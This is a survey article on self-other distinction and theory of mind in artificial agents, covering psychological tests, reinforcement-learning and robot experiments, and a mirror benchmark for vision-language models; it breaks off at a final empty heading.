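# Self-Other Distinction and Theory of Mind in Reinforcement-Learning Agents

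## What a self-other distinction is and how it relates to theory of mind

A self-other distinction is the ability to treat one's own body, actions or beliefs differently from someone else's. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and perceptions to others and use them to predict what they will do. Psychologists developed both ideas by studying children, adults and animals. Computer scientists later applied them to artificial agents, including reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Their experiments bear on whether such an agent learns to tell itself apart from the others around it, and whether an agent that passes a test made for children or chimpanzees represents anyone's mind.

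### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

In *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2022) built a grid of squares with walls, boxes and some food, modelled on an experiment in which chimpanzees compete for food. A program, the agent, controls one marker on the grid. At each time step it receives an observation, a small picture of the squares it can see from where it stands, and picks an action: forward, backward, turn left or turn right. Reaching the food earns a reward, which is a number, and walking up to an empty box can incur a small penalty, so that random guessing earns less.

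The learned rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed is its policy. At first the policy is close to random. Over many thousands of rounds a learning algorithm shifts it, making an action more likely when more reward than usual followed. What the algorithm tries to maximise is normally the sum of all rewards, with later ones shrunk:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, food worth 10 points counts for 8.1 if the agent gets it on the third step and 3.9 on the tenth, so the shorter route is worth more to the agent, which is not told what food is.

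Michelson and colleagues offer two versions of the picture the agent sees. In one, the agent's marker always sits at the same place and faces the same way, so the designers have already settled which body belongs to the agent. The other shows the whole grid in fixed coordinates, so the agent has to work out which marker it controls from what moves when it acts, or from which areas are dark to it.

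An agent that sees only part of its world faces partial observability. For example, an agent might watch food go into one of five identical boxes and then have to wait a dozen steps before moving. By then the boxes look alike, so a policy that uses only the current observation can only guess. The usual remedy is a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a list of numbers from step to step. It computes each new list from the old one and the latest observation, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the action depends on that list. Training determines what the numbers represent, and nobody labels them. If an agent keeps track of what a rival has seen, this list is the natural place to look for that information.

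Designers sometimes add an intrinsic reward, which is a bonus for something other than success at the task. The agent might receive it for predicting its next observation well. In other designs, the agent receives it when an observation surprises it, which encourages exploration. A designer who ties the bonus to predicting the agent's own body or a rival's belief has to interpret test results carefully, because the training directly rewarded the ability that the test detects.

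### Causing a movement, owning a body, keeping beliefs apart

Psychologists use "self-other distinction" for a wide range of abilities. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of specialists to judge definitions, and 84% accepted "the process by which one distinguishes between self- and other-related representations", whether those are cognitive, affective or sensorimotor. This definition covers both telling one's own arm movements from someone else's and keeping one's own opinion apart from a friend's. Its breadth is a problem for work on artificial agents, because a program may have one of these abilities without the other.

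*Agency, Ownership and the Potential Space* recounts how the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, in 2000, distinguished two parts of the bodily sense of self. Agency is the sense of being the one who causes an action, and ownership is the sense of being the one who undergoes it. In an example from *Agency and Anxiety*, a stranger pushes someone from behind. The person pushed feels that she is the one moving and also that she did not start the movement.

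Experimenters can produce either sense, ownership or agency, without the other. *The Moving Rubber Hand Illusion Reveals that Explicit Sense of Agency* describes a set-up in which the participant's hand is hidden and a wooden stick joins its index finger to that of a visible rubber hand. When she taps, both fingers move, and she usually feels that the rubber hand is hers and that she is moving it. If the experimenter moves the stick while she relaxes, the rubber hand still feels like hers, but she no longer feels that she is moving it. If the experimenter rotates the rubber hand by 180 degrees and she taps, she feels that she is moving it but not that it is hers. The average ratings in *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* follow the same pattern.

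Neither ability requires any notion of another mind. In the case of agency, a program could issue "left" or "right" commands and record how two dots on a screen move. If one dot has followed every command after a hundred steps and the other has matched about half of them, the program can tell which dot it controls. It can do this without representing what the other dot's controller sees or wants.

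*Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction* (Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of ownership. It simulates a humanoid robot lying on its back and waving its arms beneath a rotating ring of coloured boxes. A network compresses the camera image and the positions and velocities of 23 joints into two codes, one for self and one for world. It must reconstruct the joint readings and part of the image from the self code, but only image content from the world code. Because the robot's limbs move in step with its joints, the limbs end up in the self code and the boxes in the world code. The researchers suppress the world code for the first 10,000 training iterations so that a rough outline of the body forms first. The network learns by reconstructing its input and receives no reward, so this is not reinforcement learning, and the scene contains no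 second agent whose beliefs the robot could represent. Manneschi and colleagues call the self-world distinction a likely prerequisite for distinguishing oneself from a social other. That is a claim about the order of development, and a system could make the first distinction while still being far from making the second.

To keep its own beliefs separate from another agent's, an agent needs two entries for the same fact. Suppose it sees food moved from the left box to the right one while a closed door blocks its rival's view. It has to store "right" as the food's location and "left" as the location its rival believes, and use the two for different purposes. The two-dot program and the robot each store only one state of the world. Conversely, a program that reads a story can track what each character knows without having a body to recognise.

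### The false-belief test and the mirror test

"Theory of mind" is a disputed term. Quesque and colleagues recommend calling the general ability "mentalizing" and reserving "theory of mind" for mentalizing by applying everyday knowledge about how minds work. Of their panel, 80% agreed with this narrower definition, but only 27% favoured the word "mentalizing", which was chosen as the general term partly because few wanted to drop it. *Vicarious representation* points out that the paper that introduced "theory of mind" used it for the general ability. Machine-learning researchers generally do the same. For example, Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes theory of mind as an ability to attribute mental states to others.

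The standard test of that ability is the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Its best-known version uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is without considering what Sally could know.

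Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the marble alone, children could answer correctly from what they themselves know, without considering what Sally believes. Experimenters also ask where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to rule out children who lost track of the story. Even with these checks, a child could pass without theory of mind, notably by using a rule that links visible cues to answers.

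*Shame and development of self* reports that children in the first study succeeded at ages four to six. It also lists later claims of success at age three and, in studies that measured only where infants looked, at 20, 15 and even 10 months. Psychologists disagree about whether looking and spoken answers draw on the same ability; Rakoczy (2022) reviews the debate over separate implicit and explicit forms of theory of mind. The dispute also applies to grid-world agents, which cannot answer questions. Researchers infer what these agents expect from where they move, which is closer to the infant studies than to the original test.

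Psychologists and some machine-learning researchers number orders of belief differently. Psychologists count attributions. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" contains one, so the Sally-Anne test is first-order. In a second-order test, the child has to say what Anne thinks Sally thinks. Cuzzolin follows this convention, giving a person's mental model of an AI agent as an example of a first-order model. In some machine-learning papers, the count starts with the agent's own beliefs, so its belief about the marble is first-order and its estimate of Sally's belief is second-order. An agent with "second-order beliefs" in this sense has only the ability that psychologists test in four-year-olds with first-order tasks.

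The mirror test is older and measures something else. *Self-Consciousness* (Bermúdez, 2024) describes how the psychologist Gordon Gallup put a red mark on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, where they could see it only in a mirror and could not smell or feel it. The chimpanzees showed no awareness of the mark until they stood before the mirror, and then they touched and rubbed it. According to *What do animals see in a mirror* (Nautilus), the monkeys Gallup tested did not touch the mark, and he attributed this to a difference in intellect, not in speed of learning. Human infants begin to use their reflection in this way between 18 and 24 months of age.

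Gallup called his result a demonstration of a self-concept, but *Self-recognition, theory-of-mind, and self-awareness* (2010) argues that recognising oneself in a mirror probably takes only knowledge of one's own movements, with no access to one's own mental events. In terms of the distinctions above, the subject has to match the body it sees to the body it feels, which involves agency and ownership. This reading fits the finding that children pass the mirror test about two years before they give the right answer about Sally. The range of species that respond to the mark may fit it too. *Can mirror self-recognition in mice unpack the neural underpinnings of self-awareness?* (2024) discusses an experiment in which mice groomed a mark on their foreheads in front of a mirror, and uses the comparison with apes to split self-awareness into components.

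### Whether knowing others requires knowing oneself

Some forty years ago, Gallup proposed that theory of mind requires self-awareness, because an individual infers what others have in mind by monitoring its own mind in similar circumstances. *Is self‐awareness necessary to have a theory of mind?* (Calmette and Meunier, 2024) reviews the evidence on this hypothesis that has since come from comparative and developmental psychology.

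Simulation theory proposes a mechanism for theory of mind. In Bermúdez's account, the observer first asks what she would believe and want in the other person's place. She then feeds these pretended beliefs and desires into her own decision-making, which runs "offline", without leading to action, and takes the outcome as her prediction. Cuzzolin proposes as a principle for machines that an agent with no evidence about a stranger should start from its own way of thinking. A reinforcement-learning agent can do this by feeding the other agent's observations into its own policy and using the resulting action as its prediction of what the other agent will do.

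Simulation can fail in two ways. A rival that learned under a different reward will act differently on the same observations, so the prediction holds only for similar agents. The agent must also keep its own knowledge out of the simulation, or it will expect the rival to head for food that the rival never saw. In humans, holding back one's own perspective is a separate ability from inferring someone else's. *Chinese cognitive processing of ToM* cites adults with right-sided frontotemporal injuries who could still infer another person's perspective but had trouble holding back their own. Simulation therefore depends on distinguishing one's own beliefs from someone else's.

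Some animal behaviour looks like simulation. Western scrub-jays hide food and move it later if a competitor was watching, and Michelson and colleagues note that jays that have themselves been thieves are more likely to do so. They also warn that models without any theory of mind can reproduce this behaviour. The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli proposed a sharper test, in which a subject tries on several visors that look alike from a distance, some of them opaque. The subject then meets an experimenter wearing an opaque one, and could know only from its own experience that this person cannot see. Michelson and colleagues left the visor test out of their grid world because it requires learning from very few examples.

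The main rival, which philosophers call the theory-theory, denies that self-knowledge comes first. On this view, people understand their own minds, as much as other people's, through an informal theory of how beliefs, desires and actions are connected. Bermúdez quotes the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, who hold that the feeling of seeing one's own mental states directly is an illusion. The counterpart in a machine would be a single learned predictor that infers beliefs and goals from a history of behaviour, whether the agent's own or another's. Cuzzolin objects that storing so many theories about so many people would be wasteful. Bermúdez's objection seems more serious. He argues that people have sources of information about themselves, such as memory and the feel of their own limbs, that they could not have about anyone else.

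If people used one theory to understand both themselves and others, a person who is weak at reading others should also be weak at reading herself. *Beyond Theory of Mind* reports a study of 30 autistic adolescents and 26 controls in which the autistic group was worse at interpreting others (p = 0.028) but not significantly different at monitoring themselves. This is only weak evidence against a shared mechanism. The groups were small, the study tested the two abilities with unrelated tasks, and finding a significant difference on only one task does not establish that the abilities are separate.

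Understanding others may not require self-awareness at all. Modular theories, in Cuzzolin's summary, posit a specialised brain mechanism for attributing mental states. Such a mechanism need not depend on self-awareness. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* cites brain damage that abolishes mirror recognition in adults but spares their theory of mind. This would be strong evidence if the mirror test measured self-awareness, but if it measures knowledge of one's own movements, the patients may have lost only that knowledge. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* (Marraffa and Meini, 2024) reverses Gallup's order and gives theory-of-mind abilities a role in building a person's sense of identity.

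Experimenters can choose which part of an artificial agent to alter or damage, whereas the location and extent of brain injuries vary by chance. If an agent predicts others by simulation, improving its model of itself should improve its predictions about similar agents but have little effect on its predictions about different ones. If it applies one theory to every agent, including itself, damaging the part of the network that holds this theory should worsen its predictions about both itself and others. A network that only observes other agents and never acts has no behaviour of its own on which to base predictions. If it correctly predicts where Sally will look in the Sally-Anne test, that prediction, at least, does not require self-awareness.

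## Tests of whether an agent can tell which body is its own

### Finding oneself among several figures

Most programs that learn video games never have to find out which figure they control. In Pong, the learner's paddle is on the same side in every match, and in many grid worlds the designers centre the picture on the agent's marker. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) explains that centring the view helps reinforcement-learning agents generalise. In pilot tests, human players found the changing picture confusing, so the researchers gave them a fixed picture of the room, across which their own figure moved. Unlike the agents, the people in that experiment had to keep track of themselves on the screen.

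In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues tested whether people and algorithms can work out which body is their own. They define a minimal self as a representation of one's body at a particular place and time, tagged as the body taking the actions. Self-orienting is their term for working out which body to tag in a new setting. They built several tasks from simple video games in which players see several candidates and can play well only after working out which one they are. The 124 human participants came close to the best possible performance. Well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms stayed far below that level, although they excel at much more complex video games.

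An invented game shows how quickly a player could do this in principle. Four figures stand on a screen. One obeys the player's keys, and each of the other three moves up, down, left or right at random. The player presses "left". Her own figure goes left for certain, and each of the others does so with probability 1/4. The press singles out her figure if none of the others happens to go left, and the chance of that is (3/4)³, or 42%. To stay in the running after two presses, another figure has to match both, which happens one time in 16, so the chance rises to (15/16)³, or 82%. After three presses it is 95%. In general, after n presses it is

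(1 − 4⁻ⁿ)³

A player who is willing to guess does even better. If she picks at random among the figures that have matched every press so far, she is right 68% of the time after one press and 91% after two. So a good player spends two or three moves working out which figure she controls, then plays the game.

This takes some memory, because the four figures look alike in any single picture and the player has to remember which ones have already failed to match. It also takes some skill in choosing what to press. Suppose each of the other three figures moves right 70% of the time and in each other direction 10% of the time. Pressing "right" then singles out the player's figure only 3% of the time, whereas pressing "left" does so 73% of the time, so "left" is the better first move even if the coin she wants is to the right.

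Both requirements are difficult for standard reinforcement learning. A recurrent network could store which figures have failed, but it has to learn that storing this is useful, and that a move that earns nothing now can lead to reward ten moves later. Either difficulty could explain the low scores in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. The comparison also favours people because they have years of practice at moving things and watching what happens, while a standard algorithm starts from random connections. The result is therefore good evidence that skill at complex games does not bring self-orienting with it, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning could not produce self-orienting with a different design or training.

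### Treating whatever one controls as oneself

Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, give a reinforcement-learning agent a separate procedure for locating itself. The agent plays the Atari games Pong and Breakout, and receives the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of a picture. The position of its own paddle is somewhere among those bytes, unlabeled.

The program first picks the 10% of the bytes that change most, which makes about 13 candidates. For each one it estimates how probable the next value is, first from the current value alone and then from the current value together with the action just taken. The score of a candidate is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

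PMI = log₂ [ P(wₙ | aₙ₋₁, wₙ₋₁) / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) ]

Here w is the value of the byte, a is the action and n counts the time steps. PMI is pointwise mutual information, measured in bits. After several thousand steps, the program keeps the candidates whose average score is at least one bit and deletes the rest. An average of one bit means that knowing the action roughly doubles the probability of the value that then occurs.

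Suppose the paddle can go up, go down or stay, and the agent chooses each equally often. The program gives the paddle's next position a probability of 1/3 without the action and 1 with it. The ratio is 3 and the score is 1.58 bits, so the byte is kept. The byte for the opponent's paddle scores about zero because the action makes little difference to where that paddle goes next. The threshold is fairly strict. In a game with only two equally frequent actions, a body that always followed the action would score exactly one bit, and the slightest unreliability would disqualify it. Pivovarov and Shumsky also write the numerator as the joint probability of the action and the new value. Taken literally, this version would give the agent's paddle a score of zero, because that joint probability is also 1/3. They presumably mean the formula above.

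In the mature model they describe, only one candidate remained after 5,000 games, and it was the correct one. The agent uses this candidate to choose its actions. One group of modules proposes the most valuable next state of the whole game, which includes a position for the paddle. A second group votes for the action that has most often moved the paddle from its current position to the proposed one. If too few votes agree, the agent acts at random.

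SARSA is an older reinforcement-learning method, DQN is a well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, and MARTI-4 is the predecessor of MARTI-5 and lacks its self-finding procedure. After 50,000 games of training, the average difference between points won and points lost was as follows:

| Player | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.4 | −4 |
| SARSA | −19 | 5.2 |
| MARTI-4 | −15.8 | not reported |
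| MARTI-5 | −11.5 | 50 |
| Average human | −3 | 31 |
| DQN | 20 | 168 |

Pivovarov and Shumsky write that MARTI-5 outperforms the average human on both games, but their figures support this only for Breakout. DQN does far better on both without a separate procedure for finding its paddle, so these games evidently do not require one. The claim that separating self from world improves play rests on a 4.3-point gain in Pong from MARTI-4 to MARTI-5. Pivovarov and Shumsky do not report a run of MARTI-5 with the procedure switched off, so other differences between the two versions could explain some or all of the gain.

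They expect critics to object that the program has only located something on the screen and has not distinguished itself from anything. They reply that an Atari game contains nothing more to find. The agent's body is a paddle that moves along one line, and nothing else in the input could plausibly count as the self, so locating the controllable part amounts to representing oneself. They think the same method would produce a richer self-model for an agent with a richer body, and that the difference between locating and representing would largely disappear.

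The first half of this reply seems right to me as far as Atari goes.

The second half is a forecast, and with richer bodies, an agent would sometimes control things outside its body or lack control of parts of it. A robot holding a stick controls the tip about as directly as its fingers, so a program that looks for controllable inputs would count both as itself. A limp arm that someone else was moving would score zero, although it would still be attached. People in the rubber-hand experiment still felt that the hand was theirs while the experimenter moved it. MARTI-5 has a working test for agency but nothing that corresponds to this sense of ownership.

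### Robots that match what they feel to what they see

A robot can compare its view of a body with the readings from its own joint sensors. The best-known robot experiments use this comparison, but the robots learn to predict or match their sensory data without the rewards used in reinforcement learning.

In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) ask whether the robot is generating what it senses, instead of asking "is that me?" Their robot, TIAGo, has one arm with seven joints and a camera in its head. It waves the arm left and right in front of a mirror, another robot or a person. The method uses only movement in the camera image and ignores what the bodies look like.

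It relies on two neural networks. The first is a classifier that receives the speeds of the seven joints and a tally of the directions in which things in the image are moving, and outputs the probability that the arm caused the movement. The robot trains this classifier beforehand by watching its own hand without a mirror. The second network is a forward model, which predicts from the joint angles where the hand will appear in the image and how uncertain that prediction is. In front of a mirror, the predictions are wrong because the hand appears somewhere else. The large error triggers a new round of learning, which uses only movements that the classifier attributes to the arm.

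The program then adds up evidence. If one leaves out the terms that do not depend on the latest error, each new image changes the running total by

−½ eᵀΣ⁻¹e + ln p

where e is the gap between the predicted and the observed position of the hand, Σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and p is the classifier's probability. A prediction that is off by one standard deviation costs half a point, and one that is off by three costs 4.5 points. A classifier output of 0.9 costs 0.1 points, and an output of 0.1 costs 2.3. Another person's hand, waving in its own rhythm, soon runs up a large penalty. The program turns the total into a probability that the moving thing is the robot, and it stops when that probability is high enough.

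Lanillos and colleagues report that the robot recognised itself with the mirror at different angles and distinguished its own arm from another robot's and a person's. Their procedure suggests that if someone copied every wave without delay, the classifier would mistake that person's hand for the robot's, and the forward model would then learn the positions of the wrong hand. Lanillos and colleagues think a subject can pass at least part of the mirror test without being self-conscious, and they agree with critics that today's robots may not recognise themselves in the way that chimpanzees do.

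Six years later, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, set a harder version of the problem for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. A fixed camera in front of the robot films it together with a person, and standard software extracts both silhouettes from the image. The robot's network receives the joint angles and the direction its body faces, and has to pick the robot's silhouette. It isn't told which silhouette is correct during training, and it has no description of the robot's shape.

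The training works without labels because of a simple asymmetry. In any frame, one of the two silhouettes fits the current joint angles. The silhouettes from some other moment probably do not, because the robot has moved in the meantime. One network turns the joint angles into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. The similarity sₖ between the joint angles and silhouette k determines how much weight the silhouette gets:

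αₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)]

With τ set to 0.003, even a small difference in similarity gives one silhouette nearly all the weight. For example, similarities of 0.51 and 0.50 give weights of 97% and 3%. The program merges the two silhouettes according to these weights, then adjusts both networks so that the joint angles resemble the merged silhouette from the same frame more closely than those from the 31 other frames in the batch. A person's silhouette helps little with this because it varies independently of the robot's joints, so the weight shifts to the robot's own silhouette during training.

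On frames held back from training, the network picked the right silhouette 99.69% of the time when the other body was a person. It could have done this by picking whichever silhouette looked like a robot, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test in simulation with two identically built robots and got 99.50%. When they gave both silhouettes equal weight in the merging step, accuracy fell to 75.09% with the person and 95.78% with the second robot.

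Chen and colleagues also gave the task to four vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. With two identical robots, GPT-5.5 scored 62%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 59%, InstructBLIP 51% and LLaVA v1.6 49%, where chance is 50%. The researchers describe the models as at or only marginally above chance. That description does not fit LLaVA's 77% in the scenes with a person, but its drop to 49% with two robots suggests that it had been telling the bodies apart by appearance.

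The test with identical robots is easier than it sounds because the researchers paired silhouettes at random from two separate pools, so the second robot never imitated or reacted to the first. It also tests only posture at a single instant. The network receives no motor commands, and if someone else moved the robot's arms, its joint sensor readings would still match the correct silhouette. This robot thus has something like ownership without agency, the reverse of MARTI-5.

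Choosing the wrong silhouettes makes a robot's model of its own body less accurate. Chen and colleagues used the selected silhouettes to train a self-model that predicts which points in space the robot's body fills for any setting of its joints. The overlap between predicted and true body outlines, where 1 is perfect, was 0.902, the same as with flawless labels. When they deliberately swapped some silhouettes for those of the other body, the overlap fell to 0.867 with 90% of the labels correct, 0.716 with 70% and 0.107 with 50%. Even a small share of wrong labels made the model predict patches of body where the other figure had stood. Using the self-model trained on the selected silhouettes, the robot brought its hand close enough to a small lamp to switch it on in 44 of 50 trials. When the lamp was behind a board with a round hole in it, 10 of 14 planned movements succeeded.

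Chen and colleagues argue that imitation, coordination and theory of mind all require a distinction between self and other, but their experiment does not test this claim.

### A mirror test for vision-language agents

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tests eight vision-language models, each controlling a simulated humanoid in a three-dimensional room. The model cannot see its body's colour from its first-person view. The room contains a mirror and three coloured cubes, and the model succeeds if it walks up to the cube that matches its body and selects it. At each step the model receives the current image, a short history and its position. It replies with a movement, a statement of its own colour (which may be "unknown") and, at the end, a choice of cube. The researchers did not train the models on the task, so this is not a reinforcement-learning experiment either.

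The models get more help than Gallup's chimpanzees did. Nothing in the room labels the mirror, but the instructions tell the model to identify its body colour "using mirror evidence". Ziliotto and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may draw on what they learned about mirrors in training. The test therefore measures whether a model can use a reflection to choose the right action, not whether it would discover how to use a mirror by itself.

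Of the five conditions, the first is the basic task. The second removes the mirror but keeps everything else, including the instruction to use it. In the third, the model's instructions open with a false statement about its colour. The fourth adds one to six other robots, which are visible both directly and in the mirror and may be the same colour as the model's own body. In the fifth, the model explores a cluttered room with moving robots and a partly hidden reflection. There are no cubes to select, and the score depends on the colour the model gives for itself at the end. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

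| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other robots | Cluttered room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 |
| Gemma4 26B | 57 | 10 | 29 | 19 | 5 |
| Gemma4 31B | 57 | 5 | 33 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 10 | 33 | 38 | 19 |
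| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 0 |

Picking a cube at random gives 33% in the first four conditions, and naming one of the ten colours at random gives 10% in the last. Many scores are below 33% because a run in which the model never selects a cube counts as a failure. Ministral 3 14B, for example, completed very few of the basic runs but was right in two thirds of those. The rates are also imprecise, with standard errors mostly around 10 percentage points. They are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests 21 runs per model and condition.

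The most informative comparison is between the first two columns, with and without the mirror. Without it, Qwen 3.6 Plus falls from 71% to 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 90% to 52%, so the reflection clearly contributed to their success. The mirror made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Claude succeeded in 52% of runs without a mirror, although nothing in the room should have revealed the colour. This could be luck. Someone choosing among three cubes at random would get at least 11 out of 21 right about 6% of the time, and one such score among eight models is not very surprising. Luck is a weaker explanation for Claude's results in the basic condition. It named a colour before the mirror came into view in 62% of runs, but it guessed wrong in this way and then saw the mirror in only 14%, so most of its early statements must have been right. Either some other cue revealed the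 colour or the program that logged when the mirror was visible missed some brief glimpses. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute the successes without a mirror to shortcuts or guessing.

Failure to look in the mirror was seldom the main problem. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in every basic run and still failed in 43% of them. Ministral had it in view in 86% and failed in 90%. Having the mirror in view was therefore a poor guide to success, and the models' statements about themselves were an even poorer one. Without a mirror, Claude claimed a body colour in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. GPT 5.1 did so in 38% and usually kept exploring for almost the whole run. The models had instructions not to invent visual evidence, but also to use evidence from a mirror that did not exist.

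The false statement about colour lowered Claude's success rate the most, from 90% to 14%, although Claude saw the mirror in every run. GPT 5.1 stayed at 52%. The statement was in the system prompt, where developers assign a model its role, and developers train models to go along with such roles. Claude may therefore have deferred to the instructions, or it may have failed to recognise its reflection, and the success rate doesn't show which. This complicates Ziliotto and colleagues' interpretation of the condition as a conflict between what a model sees and a false belief about itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in a different way. It named its true colour at some point in 95% of these runs but chose the right cube in only 33%.

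The condition with other robots comes closest to a test of self-other distinction. It is meant to make the model move and watch which reflection moves with it, as TIAGo does. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 71% of runs, and Claude and Qwen in 67%. However, the models may have succeeded without using movement. A model could pick the reflection directly opposite its viewpoint, and when another robot has the same colour, a model that mistakes that robot for itself still reaches the right cube.

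In the cluttered room, success fell to 48% for Claude and 24% or less for the others. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute this to the partly hidden reflection, but they also changed the instructions. In this condition they told the model to explore the room and observe the other robots, and never told it to find out its own colour, although every reply had to include an entry for it. In most failures, the model left that entry at "unknown", which is reasonable given that it had not been clearly asked to find out its colour.

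### From bodies to beliefs

An agent passes these tests by matching two kinds of data about itself: its commands with a movement, its joint angles with a silhouette, or a reflection with the colour of a cube. It only has to recognise that the other figures don't match, and doesn't need to work out what any of them has seen or expects.

A small change to the game with four figures would make beliefs matter. Suppose one of the other figures belongs to a second player. The first player can see which figure is his, but he has to find out by pressing keys. He presses "up", and both his own figure and a random one go up. He mistakes the random one for his own and wants to steer it to a coin on its left, while his real figure stands to the left of the coin. To predict that he will press "left", the first player has to track both the figure he controls and the one he believes he controls, and base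 her prediction on his belief. If she used only her own knowledge of which figure is his, she would expect him to press "right".

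## Agents rewarded for modelling their own states

Some of an agent's properties are not visible in its appearance, such as how accurately it predicts what happens next, or what it would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. A designer who wants an agent to keep track of these properties can make its reward depend on them. Researchers have tried this in several ways and described the resulting agents as self-aware, introspective or self-reflective. Whether those words fit depends on what the agent must represent to earn the reward, and on whether it could earn as much with a cruder mechanism.

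### Seeking out one's own mistakes

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, simulated a room ten metres square containing one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders, and a spherical agent with a camera. The agent could move, turn, and push or twist any object it saw within two metres. It had no task, and its behaviour came entirely from the interaction between two networks.

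One network is a world model. In the main version of the experiment it receives the camera images from before and after an action and has to work out what the action was. The other is a self-model. It receives the two latest images and a possible next action, and predicts how large the world model's errors will be over the next T steps. The program adds up the predicted errors to get a total σ(a) for each action a, and chooses among actions with probabilities proportional to

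exp(β σ(a))

where β is a fixed number. With β = 1, an action with a total of 5 is about 20 times as likely as one with a total of 2. The agent therefore mostly does things that its world model is likely to get wrong. The world model then trains on the results and improves, the self-model learns that these errors have shrunk, and the agent moves on to something harder.

Three kinds of behaviour appeared, always in the same order. At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the world model's error fell as it learned the effects of those movements. Then the error rose again because the agent had begun to approach and push objects, and the effects of pushing are harder to predict. An object was within reach in about 60% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. Finally, in rooms with two objects, the agent gathered both and played with them together. This last stage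 appeared when the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead but not when it predicted five, presumably because bringing two objects together takes more than five steps.

When an object was within reach, the curious agent's world model identified the applied force correctly 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the randomly acting agent's. Haber and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the image features the networks had learned. The classifiers identified the correct shape out of 16 in 28.5% of cases using the curious agent's features and 12.3% using the random agent's.

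"Self-aware" in the title refers to the self-model, which Haber and colleagues describe as representing the agent's awareness of its own internal state. That state is competence, meaning how well the world model will do after a given action. This is similar to a student knowing which exercises she is likely to get wrong. However, the room contains no other agent whose competence could differ, and nothing in the training marks the errors as the agent's own. If the designers had trained the self-model on the errors of a second agent's world model, it would have learned to predict those in the same way.

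The self-model also resembles a standard part of many reinforcement-learning agents. Q-learning, for example, estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. If the reward is the world model's error, that estimate is a forecast of the agent's own future errors, much like σ(a). If making such a forecast counts as self-awareness, any Q-learner with this reward would be self-aware. The experiment can't show whether a separate self-model adds anything, because no control agent was curious without one. The controls either acted at random or had a world model with a frozen, random visual system. The agent with the frozen visual system still had an object within reach in 48% of frames, so playing with objects is not a sign that an agent has learned much about them.

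### Curiosity about other agents

An agent that seeks out situations where it makes errors can get stuck on something it will never learn. Haber and colleagues give the example of pressing an object straight into the floor. The object stays still however hard the agent presses, so the agent cannot tell from the images how much force it used, and its error stays high. Researchers call this the white-noise problem, after the random flicker of an untuned television.

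Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, avoid rewarding the agent for random motion by rewarding improvement in its predictions instead of prediction error. Their program keeps two copies of the world model, the current one and a running average of past versions. The reward is the error of the old copy minus the error of the current one. This difference is near zero for static things, where both errors are near zero, and for random motion, where both are large. The agent therefore earns a reward only for things it is in the process of learning.

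The agent stands in the centre of a room and can only turn to look around. Plain spheres behave differently in each quarter of the room. In the main test, one sphere stays still, one moves back and forth and one moves at random, while the fourth quarter contains one of four "animate" behaviours: a sphere visits objects in turn, one sphere chases another, a sphere copies another's path after a delay, or a sphere plays peekaboo, hiding when the agent looks at it and coming out when the agent looks away. Each animate behaviour has a regular version and a noisier one, giving eight tests. The progress reward led to faster learning than every rival form of curiosity in seven of them and to better final predictions in six, counting the best five of ten runs.

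Peekaboo is the only case in which the agent has to take itself into account to predict someone else, because the sphere's next position depends on where the agent is looking. The world model can do this because it receives the agent's own turns as an input. It predicts only positions, and its task is made much easier because software supplies the coordinates of every sphere in view and the designers specify which spheres influence each other. Kim and colleagues' agent chooses actions with an ordinary Q-learning network that estimates future reward. This network serves the same function as the 2018 self-model but isn't called one.

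Haber and colleagues suggested that if other agents were in the room, the self-model would also have to predict those agents' actions, which might provide a link to theory of mind. The progress reward encourages an agent to watch others only because their movements are hard to predict but learnable. It doesn't depend on what those others know or want, whereas some later designers have rewarded agents for predicting another agent's beliefs.

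### Inferring one's own pain

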